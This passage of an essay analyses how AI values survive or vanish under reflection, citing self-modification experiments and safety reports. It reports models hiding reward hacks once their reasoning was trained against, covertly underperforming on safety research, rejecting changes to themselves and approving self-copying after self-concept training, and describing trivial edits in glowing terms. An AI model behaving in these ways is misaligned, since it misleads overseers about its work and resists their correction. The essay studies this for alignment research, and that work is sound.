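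Soares also imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. It could become more consistent either by extending that kindness to people it can't see or by concluding that the kindness was a quirk and dropping it. People face a similar choice when they notice that they would save a drowning child in front of them but do little for children far away.

He expects good qualities like kindness to get "shredded under reflection", but not simply because they are weak. In his human example, the weaker feeling wins. Someone greatly enjoys being snide about a group she dislikes and has only a faint doubt about it. As she thinks it over, the doubt grows, and she gives up being snide.

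This complicates the idea that reflection lets the dominant drives suppress the rest, because a drive can dominate everyday behaviour but have little influence on how a person judges herself. The doubt had an advantage because it was about the pleasure, and the person took it seriously when she stopped to think. Nora's wish to draw could prevail in the same way if it took the form of a small doubt about whether partnership was worth having.

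It is also unclear whether the person has lost her pleasure in being snide or still thinks of cutting remarks at parties and keeps them to herself. Soares says she comes to "flinch away" from snideness, which sounds rather like holding something back.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's 2025 book with Yudkowsky, develops the argument. In it, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* responds to the hope that a clever enough AI would notice and repair flaws in its goals. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about experiments has a reason to improve them, whatever its goals are. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will judge that desire by its current preferences, and will find that keeping the desire is a good way to get such cheesecakes.

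The supplement applies this to curiosity, which makes a mind look for information that might turn out to be useful. A smarter AI could calculate directly which information was worth having, and it might remove its curiosity as obsolete unless it had become fond of it. Nothing would be lost if curiosity was only a way of finding useful facts, but if there was something else good about being curious, the AI would lose that too and see no reason to regret it.

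Small accidents could decide which values survive. The authors know several people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought they had one day when they were about six. These people doubt that the same thought would have come to them later that week, or that it would have had the same effect.

The argument works well against the idea that intelligence alone would lead an AI to human values. It gives less support to the prediction that a weak value will be the one an AI discards. An AI that judges changes by its current preferences, including a slight preference for kindness, has a slight reason to keep that preference. It would remove it only if doing so served another of its preferences. The supplement describes how a person who drives the same route to the supermarket a hundred times may grow fond of the route. An AI that formed attachments like this would have a reason to protect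 its old impulses. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that AIs would relate to their own workings as people do, but this is a guess, since nobody has built such minds yet.

### Merging most values and dropping the last

An AI might gain a simpler set of values by dropping one. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent can start to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who begins with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about welfare.

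Ngo thinks two preferences decide how far an agent replaces its values with fewer, broader ones. A preference for simplicity favours doing so, while conservatism favours keeping the values the agent already has. Utilitarians care about simplicity far more than most people do. An AI could lean either way. Training tends to favour simple solutions, but it also changes a network gradually, and developers want models whose behaviour doesn't suddenly shift. Ngo suspects that AIs will have less need to simplify than people do, because their networks are much less limited in size than a human brain.

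Someone who systematizes their values can undo one of them without openly rejecting it. In one of his examples, a person values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and concludes that honesty matters only because it is useful. From then on she lies whenever lying is useful. She could say that her new view includes honesty, and in a sense it does, but her old self would have objected to each lie. An AI might similarly merge its curiosity with a habit of collecting tools and resources, and end up seeking power. Or it might merge human morality with a habit of cooperating with other AIs, and become benevolent towards everyone.

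Ngo considers an AI with N values, of which N − 1 merge into one. The remaining value is then disproportionately complex compared with the rest, so the AI could greatly simplify its values by dropping it.

Suppose, for example, that an AI has five values and each takes 10 units of some resource to represent, for a total of 50. Dropping one would save 20 percent. If the other four then merge into a single value that takes 12 units, the total falls to 22, and dropping the fifth would save about 45 percent.

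But dropping the fifth value saves 10 units in both cases. If the AI weighs the units saved against the loss of a value, the merger gives it no new reason to drop the fifth one. The argument needs another assumption, perhaps that the AI cares about the proportion saved, or that the fifth value used to share concepts with the other four and takes more to represent now that they have gone. Ngo doesn't say which, and he calls the framework speculative. Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium has a similar built-in bias, because it penalizes Nora more for adding a second principle than for giving up her drawing.

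One commenter on the essay asked why a mind would systematize its values. If it values three things and discovers that one simpler thing tends to produce all three, it could use the simpler thing as a shortcut and still care about the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts. Someone whose rules forbid both lying and betraying a friend doesn't know what to do when she can't avoid one of them, and systematizing gives her an answer. Another commenter pointed out that she could instead add an exception each time two rules clash, as chess players do when their rules of thumb grow more detailed with experience. Her values would then become more complex as she reflected.

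The first commenter did think a mind would sometimes have good reason to delete a value. He imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing somebody in public. The psychopath would always lose more money and power by killing than the thrill was worth, so he never acts on the urge. He might as well train himself out of it, since he would behave the same and no longer have to consider it.

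That works only if the value would lose in every situation the mind will ever face. Nora's wish to draw loses to her career every evening, but it might win if the firm gave her a paid year off. If she had deleted it because it always lost, she would have made a mistake she could never notice. The commenter allows for this. A mind could keep a version of the value that becomes active only where it might win, and ignore it the rest of the time.

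Another commenter questioned whether systematizing happens as often as it seems to, writing that many people who call themselves strict utilitarians look more like a confused verbal part fighting other parts, "which are sometimes suppressed". A third reader compared the simple theory to a map. The person's real values are still there, and she will probably feel bad when following the map means acting against them.

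If they are right, some of Ngo's human examples are cases of suppression, and we can learn little from them about how values merge. We could check by watching how the utilitarian behaves under strain. If she has stopped valuing honesty for its own sake, a useful lie shouldn't bother her. Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that neither systematizing nor conserving one's values completely is desirable. But he thinks finding the right amount would require a theory of mind and morality that nobody has.

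### Collapse to a single goal

In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Seth Herd raises the possibility that an AI trained to pursue several goals could end up with only one after enough reflection and self-modification. He observes that this doesn't happen to people. For instance, most people who wanted to help others before losing their religion still want to afterward, and only change their minds about how.

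People may keep several goals only because they have limited intelligence and little ability to rewrite themselves. Herd adds that their brains keep rewarding them for pursuing these goals, for example when they make someone else happy, which makes the drives hard to argue away. An AI that no longer received rewards after training would lack this protection for its weaker goals. In 2025, Herd described another way for one goal to take over. A model that can remember its conclusions from one task to the next may notice that its goals compete for time, rank them, and then protect the ranking from later change, even if it was reasoning poorly when it ranked them.

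Each of these views suggests something to look for when a model revises itself.

| View | What mainly decides which values survive | A result that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Udell | Whether a value can plan and bargain | Weak values still affect behaviour after revision |
| Soares | How the mind happens to resolve conflicts | Similar starting points lead to different values |
| Ngo | The balance of simplicity and conservatism | Values become fewer and broader, and outliers disappear |
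| Herd | Whether anything keeps several goals in place | One goal gradually takes over |

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Early experiments barely addressed these questions. In 2024 Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models of GPT-4's generation handled a hierarchy of goals sensibly, moving up from a subgoal to the goal it served. They didn't ask the models to reconsider the top goal.

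Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer. He gave six models, released in 2024 and 2025, the tools to write their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. In each run, the model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it and began another draft or declared itself finished. Some runs had no assigned goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and some asked it to make itself better in whatever way it chose. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

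Stroganov tracked four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one value that an earlier version of its prompt had mentioned.

The two Claude models tended to lose values by shortening their prompts. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a 269-word prompt with sections on honesty, curiosity and embracing uncertainty. It expanded the prompt to 371 words, then cut it four times. The entire final version was "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty. The model's stated reason was that values produce behaviour and that instructions for carrying them out are "overhead".

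This is fairly close to what Ngo describes, with simplicity prevailing over conservatism. But the other models didn't show the same preference for simplicity. Grok-4, when asked to improve itself, kept adding worthy causes to a list, and one of its last changes added the words "health literacy". GPT-5.1's prompt grew to about 2,800 words in one happiness run, mostly because the model kept adding permission to feel pleased about things. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro added and removed values at a roughly constant rate. So a preference for simplicity seems to be a trait of some models, not something reflection produces in all of them.

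In its happiness runs, Gemini returned to values it had rejected. It gave itself a series of named characters, each of which began by criticising the last. In one run the Gardener replaced the Weaver, objecting that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. Later the model found the Gardener too burdened with responsibility. Yet the Weaver appeared three times in that run and the Gardener four. This is more like Plato's democratic soul than a negotiation, since the objections to a character didn't stop the model from adopting it again.

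No single goal took over in the way Herd feared. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as a value in most runs of every model. Curiosity survived even though Soares and Yudkowsky's supplement names it as something an AI might strip out. But these models learned from human writing, which generally praises curiosity, and they were not capable enough to replace it with explicit calculation.

Stroganov also measured how alike the final prompts were in the values they mentioned, on a scale where 1 means an identical set. Prompts by the same model averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 for prompts by different models. A model's character therefore had some influence on its final prompt, but chance could still play a large part. This gives Soares only a little support, because the figures are based on the words in a prompt.

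### Crossing a value off the list

A model that deletes "helpfulness" from its prompt keeps its trained weights, which are mostly what make it helpful. With no prompt at all, these models still answer as ordinary assistants. For the five models whose originals were still available, the final prompts were closer to the values the unmodified model gave when asked directly than to those any other model gave.

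Stroganov checked whether the revisions changed anything, using runs in which the model was trying to improve. He had the model answer a question it had used as a test, once under the old prompt and once under the new one, and asked a judge to pick the better answer. The judge was the same model under the old prompt, and it didn't know which answer was which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. One GPT-4o run went on for 101 versions. In all 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, the judge couldn't reliably tell the answers apart.

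The model had described these changes in glowing terms, calling its fiftieth version a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and cultural insight when it had mostly swapped adjectives in the forty-ninth. GPT-5.1 did worse, with the judge preferring the old answer in eight comparisons and the new one in three. None of the models' 631 notes and explanations included the possibility that a difference between two versions was due to chance. Like Nora's report of feeling settled, a model's account of why it revised its values is therefore poor evidence of what happened to them.

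These runs provide little evidence about suppression. Nothing suggests that the Claude model was suppressing its helpfulness when it deleted the word. To find out whether a deleted value had lost any influence, an experimenter could give the model a choice in which that value conflicts with one still in the prompt. If the model favors helpfulness less often than it did before the deletion, the deletion has weakened that value.

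*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an experiment in which each coding agent received a value to work by, such as openness or conservation. On one benchmark, agents given openness wrote better programs than those given conservation. When the agents could edit their values after every round, the performance gap between the best and worst values shrank to about a third of its original size. Agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better.

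That looks like compromise, but editing may instead have let each agent drift from its assigned value back towards the habits it learned in training. If so, those habits displaced the assigned value in every case, whether or not the value was useful. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because two agents can get the same score while acting on quite different values.

### Rankings that change with the question

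An AI can protect a weak value only if it notices that value when it reviews its values, and what it notices depends on how someone asks. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares how ten models rated ten basic human values in the abstract with how they ranked them in concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition rose in the concrete conflicts for all ten models, and self-direction rose for eight. Broad values about how society should work tended to fall.

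Tradition may well be a minority value in a language model. A model that reflected only on abstract statements might decide that tradition hardly mattered to it and revise itself accordingly, whereas it might decide to keep tradition if it worked through cases about families and funerals. People have the same difficulty. Nora would probably list different values at her desk than she would outside the art shop.

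*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) surveys research on conflicting values in models and notes that their priorities also shift when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In Stroganov's runs, 99 percent of the system prompts mentioned the user when the task was to improve, but only 31 percent did when it was to become happier. Serving the user is among the things these models are trained most to do, but most of the happiness prompts left it out because the question was about something else.

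*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether reasoning brings a model's actions closer to its stated values. The model first selects which of ten values it would encourage when advising someone. It then gives the advice, immediately in one condition and after four reasoning steps in the other. If reflection helps, the reasoned advice should match the stated values more closely. The paper's subtitle refers to cases where reasoning fails to bring advice into line with stated values.

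A model's picture of itself can also affect what it is willing to revise. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave models new self-descriptions through further training. Some of these models then rejected proposed changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than the originals did. This could happen even when the description mentioned no goals or preferences. If such an AI were asked to reconsider its values, it might refuse mainly because it had learned to think of itself as worth preserving. Refusing would protect its weaker values, along with any bad ones. However, the models only stated preferences about imagined scenarios and could not act on those preferences.

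### Keeping quiet about a shortcut

The clearest case of something persisting in a model while disappearing from what it writes comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. The report discusses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Models often mention such shortcuts in the reasoning they write before answering. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any released model, the training put direct pressure on that reasoning, so mentioning a shortcut could lower the model's reward.

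Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a training run in which words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that go with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed about the same, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

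Assuming hacks became more common at the same rate as the features that go with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but someone who relied on its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew.

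This resembles suppression in one important way, because a tendency survived while open signs of it became rarer. But suppression also keeps a drive from being acted on, and the model kept taking shortcuts. Its behavior is more like that of the repressors whose heart rates rose while they reported calm, and who showed this gap only in public. It is not ironic rebound either, because the pressure continued and the mentions became rarer. The pressure also came from the training process, so the run is no evidence that one of the model's own values was suppressing another.

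OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This more closely resembles a drive that someone holds back but that stays active, like Nora's when she fills the margins of her tax files with faces. The model could have stated its doubts as an objection, but they seem to have affected its work instead. However, the association doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, and a model may also withhold effort as a deliberate tactic, without any inner conflict.

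### Asking a model to endorse its values

Developers can try to prevent such splits by getting a model to agree with the values they give it. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect carefully on the document's core values and find that it endorses them. Anthropic also wants to avoid Claude systematically masking any internal states it may have, including negative ones and ones that conflict with the constitution.

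These two aims can work against each other. Training that rewards a model for endorsing its values may produce real agreement, or it may teach the model not to mention its objections, as the training run at Google taught a model not to mention its shortcuts. The model's output would express agreement in both cases. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It says it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement.

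A better test would present the model with conflicts in which objecting carries no penalty. Researchers could record which values a model defends in concrete conflicts before this training, then present similar conflicts afterwards in settings where its reasoning has never affected its reward. If a value no longer influences the model's choices, they could ask what reason it had learned for giving that value up. If the value still influences its choices but no longer appears in its explanations, the training has only taught it not to mention the conflict.
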